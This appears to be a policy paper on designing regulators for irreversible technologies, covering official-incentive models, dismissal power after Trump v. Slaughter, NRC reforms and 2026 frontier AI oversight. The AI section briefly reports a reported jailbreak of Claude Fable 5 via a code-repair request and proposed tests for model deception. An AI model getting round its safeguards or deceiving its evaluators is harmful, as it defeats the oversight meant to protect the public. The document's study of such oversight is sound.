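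Real losses are limited because the number of people who could die is finite, but the average harm then depends on a guess about the worst case. It is about 10 units if the worst case is about 1,000 units, and about 30 if the worst case is about a billion. For such a technology it makes more sense to fix an acceptable chance of a wrongful release first, and then look for the institution that meets it with the fewest wrongful refusals. This failure weakens the model's advice more than any of the others, because it removes the measure used to choose *ρ*.

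### Officials who do what is popular

Models of conduct in office suit regulators better than models of campaigns, because regulators reveal themselves mostly through their decisions. Maskin and Tirole ask whether an official should face re-election or have secure tenure, like a judge. They say that most of their results about judges apply equally to appointed bureaucrats whose tenure barely depends on their decisions.

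The model has two periods, and in each an official chooses between two actions. The public thinks one action is more likely to be right, and it is right with probability *p*. The official knows which action is right. With probability *π* the official wants what is best for the public, and otherwise wants the opposite. The public votes without knowing whether the first decision was right.

Officials who value another term more than making their preferred decision now will pander, choosing the popular action whether or not it is right. Otherwise, they will follow their own preferences. Voters then keep officials who chose the popular action, because those officials are more likely to share the public's interests.

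Take a technical question, such as whether to release the firm's microbe, on which the public is right only 55 per cent of the time, and suppose 70 per cent of officials share the public's interests. The expected number of right decisions out of two is as follows:

| Who decides | Official mainly wants to keep the post | Official mainly cares about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 1.10 | 1.10 |
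| An official facing re-election | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| An official with secure tenure | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Re-election works slightly better than tenure when officials care mainly about the decision, because voters can remove some of the bad ones. It works considerably worse when officials are ambitious, because their first decision is then no better than a referendum and voters learn nothing from it about whom to keep.

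Quick feedback changes the ranking. Suppose an official values another term three times as much as making their preferred decision. If the public has more than a one-in-three chance of learning the truth before the vote, even a badly motivated official makes the right first decision, and the total rises to 1.70. If the chance is lower, the official may pander completely. Elections therefore work best for decisions whose quality soon becomes obvious.

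Re-election also discourages officials from investigating. Suppose making the right decision is worth 100 to a well-motivated official. Without studying the microbe, the official would choose the popular action and be wrong 45 per cent of the time. An official with tenure would make an effort worth up to 45 to find out which action is right. One who values the next term at 60 would make an effort worth only up to 18 (0.45 × (100 − 60)), because an official who finds that the popular action is wrong must either ignore the evidence or lose the post.

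Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials with secure tenure should make technical decisions and that elected officials should make the most important decisions. The decision to release an organism that nobody can recall is both technical and important. They favor elected officials for important decisions because high stakes discourage pandering and voters can later remove officials who chose badly. But removal does little good if the first decision has already done irreversible harm. For such a release, the argument for secure tenure based on technical difficulty therefore seems stronger.

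They recommend giving tenured officials narrower discretion than elected ones, because voters learn something useful from an elected official's choices but not from a tenured official's. Australia's arrangement fits this advice, because ministers' policy principles limit what the Gene Technology Regulator may license.

Long terms would make an official less anxious to keep the post, but they also make repeated mistakes more likely. If one official makes both decisions, there is a 30 per cent chance that both are wrong. With a different official for each decision, the chance falls to 9 per cent, although the average number of right decisions is the same. If two bad releases would do more than twice the harm of one, the public should prefer shorter terms, at least until the cost of training newcomers outweighs the benefit.

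Pandering is especially harmful to minorities. A reactor might cut electricity bills for a whole country while exposing one valley to most of the risk. Maskin and Tirole find that tenured officials are the best choice when a decision is likely to hurt the minority badly, elected officials when such harm is moderately likely, and a referendum when it is unlikely.

### Sharing decisions with an unelected official

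A government can also divide a decision between a politician and a bureaucrat. In *The Unelected Hand?* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari, 2024), each proposes one of two policies. If they disagree, the bureaucrat's proposal wins with a fixed probability, which measures bureaucratic influence. This model suits a release decision better than blending does.

In the electoral model, the minister and the bureaucrat both know which policy is right, but either may be serving a special interest. Voters see only the resulting policy. An honest minister may therefore refuse to release a safe system because approving it would look like a favor to the firm. If the bureaucrat will probably make the final decision anyway, refusing does less to protect the minister's reputation, so the minister has less reason to pander.

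Lodato and colleagues find that voters may do best with an intermediate level of bureaucratic influence, high enough to stop the pandering but low enough to limit the damage a corrupt bureaucrat can do. More influence can help even when bureaucrats are more likely to be corrupt than politicians. However, an honest bureaucrat may let an honest minister's minor mistake pass to help the minister win reelection.

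Their conclusion resembles the case for an intermediate *ρ*, but the mechanism differs. For Grunewald and colleagues, limiting the winner's power gives weak candidates less reason to bluff, while for Lodato and colleagues, it gives honest politicians less reason to hide their judgement.

### Which tasks suit bureaucrats

In Maskin and Tirole's model, tenured officials need not please anyone. Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007) instead assumes that top bureaucrats want their profession and future employers to think them capable, while politicians want only enough success to win re-election. For both kinds of official, the result of a policy is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and outsiders see only the total.

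A bureaucrat gains from every improvement in the result, to the extent that outsiders credit it to ability. A politician gains only if the improvement lifts the result over the threshold for re-election. With simple assumptions about rewards and the cost of effort, the bureaucrat's effort is

*A*² / (*A*² + *N*²),

and the politician's effort is

1 / √(2π(*A*² + *N*²)).

Here *A* is the standard deviation of ability, *N* is the standard deviation of luck, and π is the usual constant, about 3.14. The ideal effort is 1.

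| Spread of ability (*A*) | Spread of luck (*N*) | Bureaucrat's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

When officials vary a lot in ability, a good result is stronger evidence of ability, so a bureaucrat works harder to achieve one. A politician works less hard, because effort has less effect on whether the result passes the threshold for re-election. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that bureaucrats suit technical tasks where ability matters more than effort, and tasks where nobody is sure that the official has the necessary skills. Judging a new kind of reactor or AI model has both features.

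Luck weakens both kinds of incentive. Alesina and Tabellini therefore say that poor monitoring is not a reason to prefer one type of official over the other. In the last row of the table, the politician works harder, but both make less than a twentieth of the ideal effort. When accidents depend mostly on luck, rewarding officials for results does little, whether they are elected or appointed.

Alesina and Tabellini's companion work favours politicians for tasks that require flexibility or compensating those who lose out. The 2004 version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* adds that politicians are a better choice when small but powerful interests have little at stake. Nuclear and AI companies have a great deal at stake, which would favour a bureaucrat. But this depends on whom the bureaucrat wants to impress, since one who hopes for an industry job may be lenient.

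### One office or two

Designers must also decide which tasks to combine. One person could judge applications and direct the response to accidents, or two people could do one task each. In Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's model, combining tasks in one office leads to more effort and information, while separating them allows a better division of effort and more freedom to replace people.

Whether one official should handle both tasks or two should split them depends on how closely skill at one task is related to skill at the other. If good judges of applications are usually good in emergencies too, two separate officials have better incentives, but a single official is easier to judge because performance on each task is evidence of skill at both. The same trade-off arises when the public cares mostly about one of the tasks.

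Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita find that separate offices are better overall when candidates differ greatly in ability, because being able to replace one bad official is worth more than the extra information. When candidates are nearly alike, whom the public picks hardly matters, so the better arrangement is the one that gives officials better incentives.

In this model officials don't know their own ability before they start, so they cannot bluff about it as candidates do in the model of Grunewald and colleagues. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita think this assumption is reasonable for managerial skill, which people often discover only by doing the job. It seems less reasonable for technical knowledge, since nominees usually know whether they can follow a reactor's safety case. Voters in the model also see the results of both tasks before they vote, but an official in charge of emergencies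 may serve a whole term without facing one.

### Elected and appointed utility regulators

Some American states elect the commissioners who set electricity prices, and in others the governor or legislature appoints them. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, explain why elected commissioners might favour consumers more. A voter has one vote for governor and bases it mainly on issues such as taxes or schools, so the governor can appoint commissioners who please the utilities without losing many votes. When commissioners run separately, regulation is the only issue in the race, so each party has a reason to choose a candidate who favours consumers.

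Besley summarises the evidence from an earlier version of the study, which compared electricity prices from 1960 to 1997 in 40 states that kept the same method of selecting regulators throughout. After adjusting for the year, each state's costs and other economic and demographic differences, the study found significantly lower residential prices in states with elected regulators. The estimated saving was about $60 per household per year at 1992 prices. Besley also cites a study by Smart that, using 1985 data, found lower telephone rates in states that elected their commissioners.

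None of the 40 states changed its method of choosing commissioners, so nobody could compare prices before and after a switch. States that elect commissioners may also differ in ways the adjustments missed. For instance, states with access to cheaper ways of generating power seem to have been more likely to adopt elections. Still, data on 49 states from 1970 to 1997 show lower electricity rates under elected regulators, who also passed on less of any change in costs to customers. Both patterns remain under a statistical method designed to separate the effect of elections from the reasons states adopted them.

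Low prices may reflect good service to consumers or pandering to them. Maskin and Tirole treat the electricity results as evidence that elected officials respond more to public opinion. They also cite Besley and Abigail Payne's finding that people filed more employment discrimination cases in states where judges faced re-election. Neither result shows which officials decided correctly.

Claire Lim and Ali Yurukoglu's *Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation* (2018) examines American electricity distribution, where a utility may hesitate to build equipment because regulators can cut its returns once it has spent the money. The paper finds too little investment in preventing power cuts. Regulators in more conservative political environments allowed higher returns, which encouraged investment, but utilities there also lost more electricity on the way to customers, a sign of laxer supervision. The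 main comparison is between political environments, so the paper neither confirms nor refutes Besley and Coate's result. It suggests, however, that a regulator who holds prices down may leave customers with a less reliable grid, which a comparison of prices alone can miss.

### Why electricity bills are a poor guide

Customers see an electricity bill every month, and researchers can compare thousands of prices, but a regulator of dangerous technology may do the job badly for years without any visible result.

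Suppose a country has 100 reactors. A careful regulator keeps the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and a lax one lets that chance double. Over a six-year term, the careful regulator has a 94 per cent chance of no accident and the lax one has an 89 per cent chance. If the public initially thought the two types equally likely, six years without an accident would raise its confidence that the regulator is careful only from 50 to 51.5 per cent. Meanwhile, the lax regulator may have saved customers money, which they would notice at once.

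The electricity studies therefore cover a setting where elections should work unusually well. They support the claim that elected regulators try harder to please consumers on matters consumers can see. When the risk is a rare catastrophe, the same pressure could lead regulators to favour lower bills over safety.

Frequent warning signs would give the public more to judge by. If inspectors found about 50 near misses a year under a careful regulator and 100 under a lax one, the public could usually tell the two apart from a single year's count. But a regulator that controlled the count could look better by recording fewer incidents. Maskin and Tirole suggest leaving such evaluations to an independent body whose members do not face re-election, since monitors who needed votes might pander as well.

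## How the power to dismiss regulators concentrates authority

Whoever can dismiss unelected regulators has some influence over their decisions. If one person can dismiss any member of a five-member commission at will, the members' votes are no longer independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been in this position since June 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the removal protection for members of a commission with almost the same design.

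### How five votes become one

Suppose the licensing body in the running example follows the NRC's voting rules, under which three of the five members make a quorum. It votes three to two against releasing the firm's system, but the president wants the release. If the president dismisses two of the three opponents, the remaining three members are still a quorum and can approve the release by two votes to one, without anyone else's agreement. After a four-to-one refusal, the president would have to dismiss three members and get the Senate to confirm one supporter. After a unanimous refusal, the president would have to dismiss four members and get two supporters confirmed.

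Members can foresee this, so a president will rarely need to dismiss anyone. Suppose each member misjudges 10 per cent of dangerous systems as safe, as in the earlier examples, and has an even chance of giving way on the rest when the president wants a release. Each member then votes to release a dangerous system 55 per cent of the time. Five members deciding by majority would release 59 per cent of such systems, compared with 0.9 per cent without the pressure. A single administrator under the same pressure would release 55 per cent, so five members do slightly worse than one. Requiring all five votes would reduce the figure to 5 per cent, but the president could raise it again by dismissing members who voted against release.

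The power to dismiss regulators has much the same effect as letting one minister fill every seat, except that it also puts pressure on members whom earlier presidents appointed. This effect is hard to measure. A president whom every member obeys has no reason to dismiss anyone, so a low number of dismissals is poor evidence of independence.

Still, somebody must be able to remove officials who are lazy, corrupt or captured by the industry they regulate. Removal protection shelters them as well as honest officials, and the best-known American dispute about it concerned a commissioner who was far from impartial.

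### Humphrey's Executor

William Humphrey joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1925. According to Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), his main qualification seems to have been loyalty to the Republican party, perhaps along with ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. President Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, dismissed him in 1933 without citing inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the causes the law allowed. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay.

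In 1926, in a case about a postmaster, the Supreme Court held that presidents may dismiss executive officials at will. But in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that Congress could protect FTC commissioners from dismissal because the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power" and merely assisted Congress and the courts.

Congress later created dozens of agencies on this pattern, including the NRC. In 2020 the Court refused to extend the protection to an agency's sole head, so for the next six years Congress could protect a regulator's leaders from dismissal only if it had more than one.

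### The dismissals of 2025

President Donald Trump challenged the arrangement soon after returning to office in 2025. His Executive Order 14215 made many independent agencies submit important draft rules to a White House office for review, as ordinary departments had done for decades. In March he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

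On 13 June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The email dismissing him gave no reason, according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), but a White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson had criticised the president in March over the order on independent agencies, The Washington Times (2025) reported. His term ran until 2029, and no president had dismissed an NRC commissioner since the agency opened in 1975 (Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

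Hanson called his dismissal "without cause" and contrary to existing law in a statement printed in the American Nuclear Society's *Trump administration begins overhaul of the NRC* (2025). The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes, however, that he did not challenge it. Slaughter challenged her dismissal.

### The majority and the dissent

On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected President, who needs deputies because he cannot do all the work alone. If the President could not dismiss them, Roberts argued, they could use his power against his wishes, and voters could no longer hold him responsible for the results. Roberts relied on Alexander Hamilton's 1788 argument that people who share charge of a government can hide their mistakes and blame each other.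 Carter made a similar case for a stronger NRC chairman in 1980.

The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and Roberts considered all of this plainly executive work. He also denied that protecting commissioners from dismissal takes politics out of regulation, arguing that commissioners who don't fear the President tend to obey Congress more. If Congress could protect any official whenever that seemed reasonable, he saw nothing to stop it from protecting the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department.

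Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. Congress had protected commissioners since 1887, and presidents of both parties had signed the laws. She accepted that accountability matters but said that stability and impartiality do too, and she thought Congress and the President should decide how to balance them. Presidents already had a good deal of influence because they often choose the chair and can shape an agency's budget. The FTC's priorities had changed with each recent administration, even though its members were protected.

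Sotomayor also argued that a commission's other safeguards depend on removal protection. Long fixed terms and limits on how many members may come from one party mean little if the President can dismiss everyone from the other party. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two members left, both Republicans.

The accountability argument is weakest for rare disasters. Voters choose a president on many issues, so a president who pressed for lax reactor licensing would probably lose few votes over it until something went wrong, perhaps long after leaving office. But voters cannot punish a protected commissioner at all. Evidence about which system makes better decisions could not have settled the case, because the majority held that the Constitution leaves Congress no choice.

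Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Congress had let independent agencies write rules and judge cases, possibly because it believed the President would not control them. It gave them those powers by simple majorities, but a president can veto any bill that takes the powers back, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of each house.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

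On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook keep her seat on the board of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause", according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). In August 2025 Trump announced he was dismissing Cook over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office.

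The Court ruled five to four that Trump had not given Cook enough notice or a chance to answer. It also held that the Federal Reserve governors' protection against removal without cause is constitutional (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). The government had argued for a power that, in the majority's words, would let a president remove a governor "at any time, for any reason", without prior notice or later review by a court (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Requiring cause gives regulators little protection if the official who dismisses them also makes the final decision on whether cause exists.

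Cook's victory is provisional. The government had asked the Court to remove her during her lawsuit, which is still ongoing. Trump could presumably try again to remove her after giving her notice and a hearing.

In *Slaughter*, Roberts said that the Federal Reserve may have a unique role because it follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without being fully controlled by any president. The exception therefore rests on history rather than on how much harm political control could do. In the Cook case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that uncertainty about the central bank's independence could destabilise the economy. The NRC, which Congress created in 1974, lacks a comparable history, so a similar argument about nuclear accidents would not help it. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear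 Safety* (2026) concludes that the NRC's members no longer have any protection from dismissal.

The ruling would affect the proposed Life Sciences Research Security Board, whose binding decisions on research funding look like executive power. It would presumably also affect any AI regulator that could refuse a licence. It makes no difference to agencies such as the FDA, whose head the President could already dismiss.

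### The NRC since Hanson's dismissal

Hanson's dismissal at first made the commission easier to block. Another member's term expired at the end of June 2025, which left two Democrats and one Republican, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC confronts “unprecedented position”* (2025). Any one of the three could stop a vote by not attending. A nuclear policy analyst quoted in E&E News' *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency’s leadership* said the NRC had worked more slowly in the past when it had only three members from different parties.

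The Senate confirmed David Wright, the Republican whose term had expired, to another term, but Annie Caputo resigned on 1 August. The commission stayed at three members until December, when Ho Nieh and Douglas Weaver took office. Trump made Nieh chairman in January 2026. All five members, including the Democrats Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano, testified to Congress in April.

Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed in May 2025, requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12. If it misses a deadline, it loses some of the fees it could charge. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) describes a plan to combine licensing and inspection in each of three divisions, so that one group is accountable for both. That should improve coordination, but Hiriart and colleagues' model suggests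 that an inspector in a separate agency has more reason to expose a bad licensing decision.

Three new rules affect who can check an application:

- In October 2026, the NRC let applicants reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments. It says that it will still review each design independently.
- A rule published on 3 November sets strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. The NRC dropped a plan to limit representation by people who are not lawyers, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).
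- A rule published on 17 November narrows the work of the NRC's committee of outside safety experts, which would no longer have to review licence renewals. It takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections (The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026)).

The last change runs against the Kemeny Commission's advice to strengthen that committee.

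The NRC's reviews have become faster. It approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. Freedom Bunker's opinion piece *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026) credits new working methods and notes that the NRC once estimated 36 months for such a licence. It also summarises a GAO report, which found that the NRC's staff fell from 2,957 to 2,477 between July 2024 and June 2026. Most people GAO asked were not worried about safety or delays, but GAO thought it too soon to assess the new methods. Crowell still voiced doubts after Hanson's dismissal, telling senators in May that the pace might not last once several applications arrived together, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*.

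It is hard to say how much of this comes from the power to dismiss. Most of the changes carry out an order that Trump signed a year before *Slaughter*, and Congress had told the NRC in 2024 to license more efficiently. A fast approval may also result from better methods or from less careful checking. Better evidence would be how often the NRC refuses applications, how often the commissioners make decisions over staff objections, and whether near misses become more common at the plants it licenses.

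### What can still disperse authority

The NRC must still have "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety before it licenses a reactor. A president cannot change that standard by order, and opponents of a licence can ask a court to enforce it. Since 2024, judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of accepting any reasonable interpretation by an agency, so a president cannot simply choose a convenient interpretation.

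The Regulatory Review describes the courts as the most powerful remaining check, but a limited one. Judges are not reactor experts, examine some parts of a licensing decision less strictly than others, and usually step in only after the agency has acted. They therefore protect well against an openly unlawful order, but poorly against a safety judgement that is slightly too lenient.

The Senate's power to confirm commissioners is a moderately strong check on dismissals, because a president who dismisses more than two commissioners needs the Senate to confirm replacements to restore a quorum. This restrains a president who wants the agency to issue approvals more than one who wants to paralyse it, and it does little when the president's party controls the Senate.

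States cannot set their own radiation safety standards for reactors, but the Supreme Court held in 1983 that they may refuse new plants on economic grounds. They cannot block plants in neighbouring states.

Civil service law protects most of the NRC's staff from dismissal at will, which makes it harder to suppress an unwelcome safety finding. But presidents can reclassify jobs that involve policy, and Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that removes this protection from tens of thousands of posts across the government. The protection also doesn't keep people from retiring or resigning. About nine in ten of the roughly 740 people who left the NRC in the two years that GAO examined did so, and the agency dismissed only four. Crowell said that the agency had lost its most experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

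The NRC's funding is a weak safeguard of its independence. Licence holders' fees cover most of its costs, but Congress sets its budget each year. The administration's proposal for 2027 is nearly $80 million below the 2026 budget and would cut almost 200 posts. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, funds itself from its earnings.

Insurers could also help, since American law requires nuclear operators to buy private insurance. According to The Regulatory Review, premiums are likely to rise for operators that cannot show they manage risk well. But the law limits operators' liability, so premiums reflect only part of the damage a severe accident could do.

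Congress might still be able to protect a body that only investigates and reports. Roberts distinguished investigating and reporting from the power to sue, and left open whether every office Congress creates holds executive power. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, may therefore have a better claim to protection than the NRC, although Sotomayor listed both among the agencies at risk. If the claim succeeds, Congress could follow Maskin and Tirole's advice by having an independent body judge a regulator's record while the President controls the regulator.

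### Japan's protected commissioners

The members of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority serve five-year terms, and the prime minister may dismiss one only for stated causes, such as misconduct or inability to do the job. When Akira Ishiwatari voted against letting reactors run longer in 2023, the government could not lawfully remove him for it. He stayed until his term ended in September 2024.

The government could then choose a more agreeable successor, so protection gave him time more than power. That time can still matter. An American president can dismiss three commissioners in a day, but a government that wants to replace three members of the authority for their views has to wait for their terms to end, and by then voters may have replaced the government.

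Removal protection guards only against pressure from the government, so it would not have cured the earlier Japanese regulators' dependence on the industry.

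## Who holds decision rights over frontier AI in 2026

No American agency licenses frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in the way that the NRC licenses reactors. Each developer decides when to release its own models. The government nevertheless found a way to stop a release before it had any procedure for approving one. On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department and withdrew its two strongest models from all customers the same day.

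The table compares that letter with seven other arrangements, two of which are only proposals.

| Arrangement | Who can halt | Who must consent to release | Who appoints and dismisses | Who pays | Who supplies the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order on voluntary review | The developer | The developer | The President | Taxpayers | The developer and classified government tests |
| Commerce letter on Claude Fable 5 (June, since lifted) | Commerce Department | Commerce, for use by foreign nationals | The President | Taxpayers | Reportedly another company and government reviewers |
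| Proposed standards body modelled on FINRA | The body, once its tests become compulsory | The body, once its tests become compulsory | Not specified | Mostly AI companies | Developers at first, later the body's own tests |
| Treasury-backed plan for an AI regulator (stalled) | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| September accord | Each company | Each company | Each company | Each company | The company and an auditor it hires |
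| Super Intelligence Force | Nobody, as a group | Nobody, as a group | The President | Taxpayers | Companies, consumers and other groups |
| European Commission | The Commission or the developer | The developer | EU governments and Parliament | EU budget | The developer and the Commission's own tests |
| OpenAI's internal process | Management or a board committee | Management | OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the board | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff |

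Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President alone can dismiss the leading officials in all the American government arrangements, so the dismissal count for each is one. Developers also supply much of the information in almost every arrangement, and no voting rule can change that.

### A review that developers may decline

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on AI and computer security. It lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The director must consult other officials but doesn't need their consent. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Under the order, this review does not authorise any compulsory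 licence or permit.

The director therefore has sole decision rights, but only over a label. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form, but describes the classified tests and the review window as significant new institutions. A later government that wanted a compulsory review would already have staff and tests, though it would still need a legal basis.

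Developers will find it harder to train a model to pass secret tests. But outsiders can't check whether the NSA has set a sensible threshold, or whether the review has caught anything the developers missed.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to fewer customers. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone instead of sorting its customers by nationality.

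An American official confirmed that the order came from Commerce, and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export bureau privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly often about semiconductor exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

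The legal basis looks doubtful. The Commerce Department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but its letter covered foreign nationals generally and didn't mention any such use. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Under both provisions, Commerce still had to show that using Fable involves an export. Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the person receives the technology itself. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Commerce has treated cloud computing, which is similar, as a service outside the export rules.

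Commerce could reply that foreign companies can train a copy of a model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to laboriously reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. The export rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export, so the possibility of copying seems a weak argument. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the restriction a week later, and a court may never settle the question.

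It is also hard to tell whether the models were dangerous. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials gave it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If so, suspending Fable protected hardly anyone, because an attacker could use another model. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had raised the concern, but the letter gave Anthropic no details.

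Commerce probably acted faster than a commission would have, but no one was required to review its decision. If one official could have ordered a halt for only a week, with a majority needed to extend it, Commerce would have had to persuade others by 19 June. The suspension lasted 18 days, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence.

A halt after release can work for a model like Fable, because the developer controls the computers it runs on, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download. Such a model is about as hard to recall as the engineered microbe in the running example. Anthropic says it worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. For a downloadable model, those weeks would have been the last chance for an effective veto.

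OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Both companies considered the government's demands excessive. An official who can stop a release can demand concessions in exchange for permission, and this kind of bargaining is a drawback of veto power. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Because the negotiations were informal, outsiders can't easily tell which concessions improved safety.

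Private letters also make it easier to single out one firm. In February the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Just Security notes that some people wondered whether the government was targeting the company. A rival seeking such a letter would need to persuade only one department. Nobody has shown that a rival did this to Anthropic, but a public procedure that applied to every developer would make it harder. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

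### Three designs for a regulator

By July the heads of three leading AI companies were promoting different regulators, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release immediately, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American-led forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would certify companies and countries. The IAEA can't close a reactor, but the forum could threaten to cut members off from frontier models and markets.

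The third design, a standards body modelled on FINRA, attracted the most support. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed it in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first submit frontier models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception. The body would consult developers about the tests at first and later write its own, which developers wouldn't see beforehand. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies.

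Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has proposed a global AI watchdog that would eventually hold a licensing right. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he envisages a board with a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. He doesn't say who would appoint the board or how it would vote.

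An independent majority may protect the public less than it seems to. Suppose a nine-member board has five independent experts and four company representatives who always vote for release. Under majority rule, the companies need only one expert's vote. If each expert independently misjudges 10 per cent of dangerous models as safe, at least one will approve a given dangerous model 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If release needed seven votes instead, at least three experts would have to err, and the figure would fall to 0.9 per cent. In practice, companies might vote against their rivals' models, which would make safe models harder to release.

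The body would also use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models and need review. A developer could keep a model's scores just below the threshold, much as American officials keep their pay below the cutoff for restrictions on later jobs. Hassabis expects the "Frontier Lab" label to carry prestige, so some developers might try to score above the threshold instead.

Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. The report didn't specify who would fund the regulator or how the SEC would handle OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't sell shares to the public. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) helps explain the choice of the SEC. It says that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers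 to self-regulatory organisations.

The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the effort had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Even a signed order probably could not have made AI companies join without a new law. Most large developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates their risk management. The forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, according to another article in Lawfare.

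### Who should pay the examiners?

If AI companies fund their own examiner, the examiner has a reason to keep them happy. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members. Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members may acquire conflicts of interest, so the board's priorities can shift even if public members still outnumber industry members.

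Hassabis wants industry to fund the body because it would need expensive researchers and a lot of computing power. The comparison with credit ratings is also imperfect, because a company selling bonds could take its business to another rating agency, but a developer couldn't avoid a single compulsory body.

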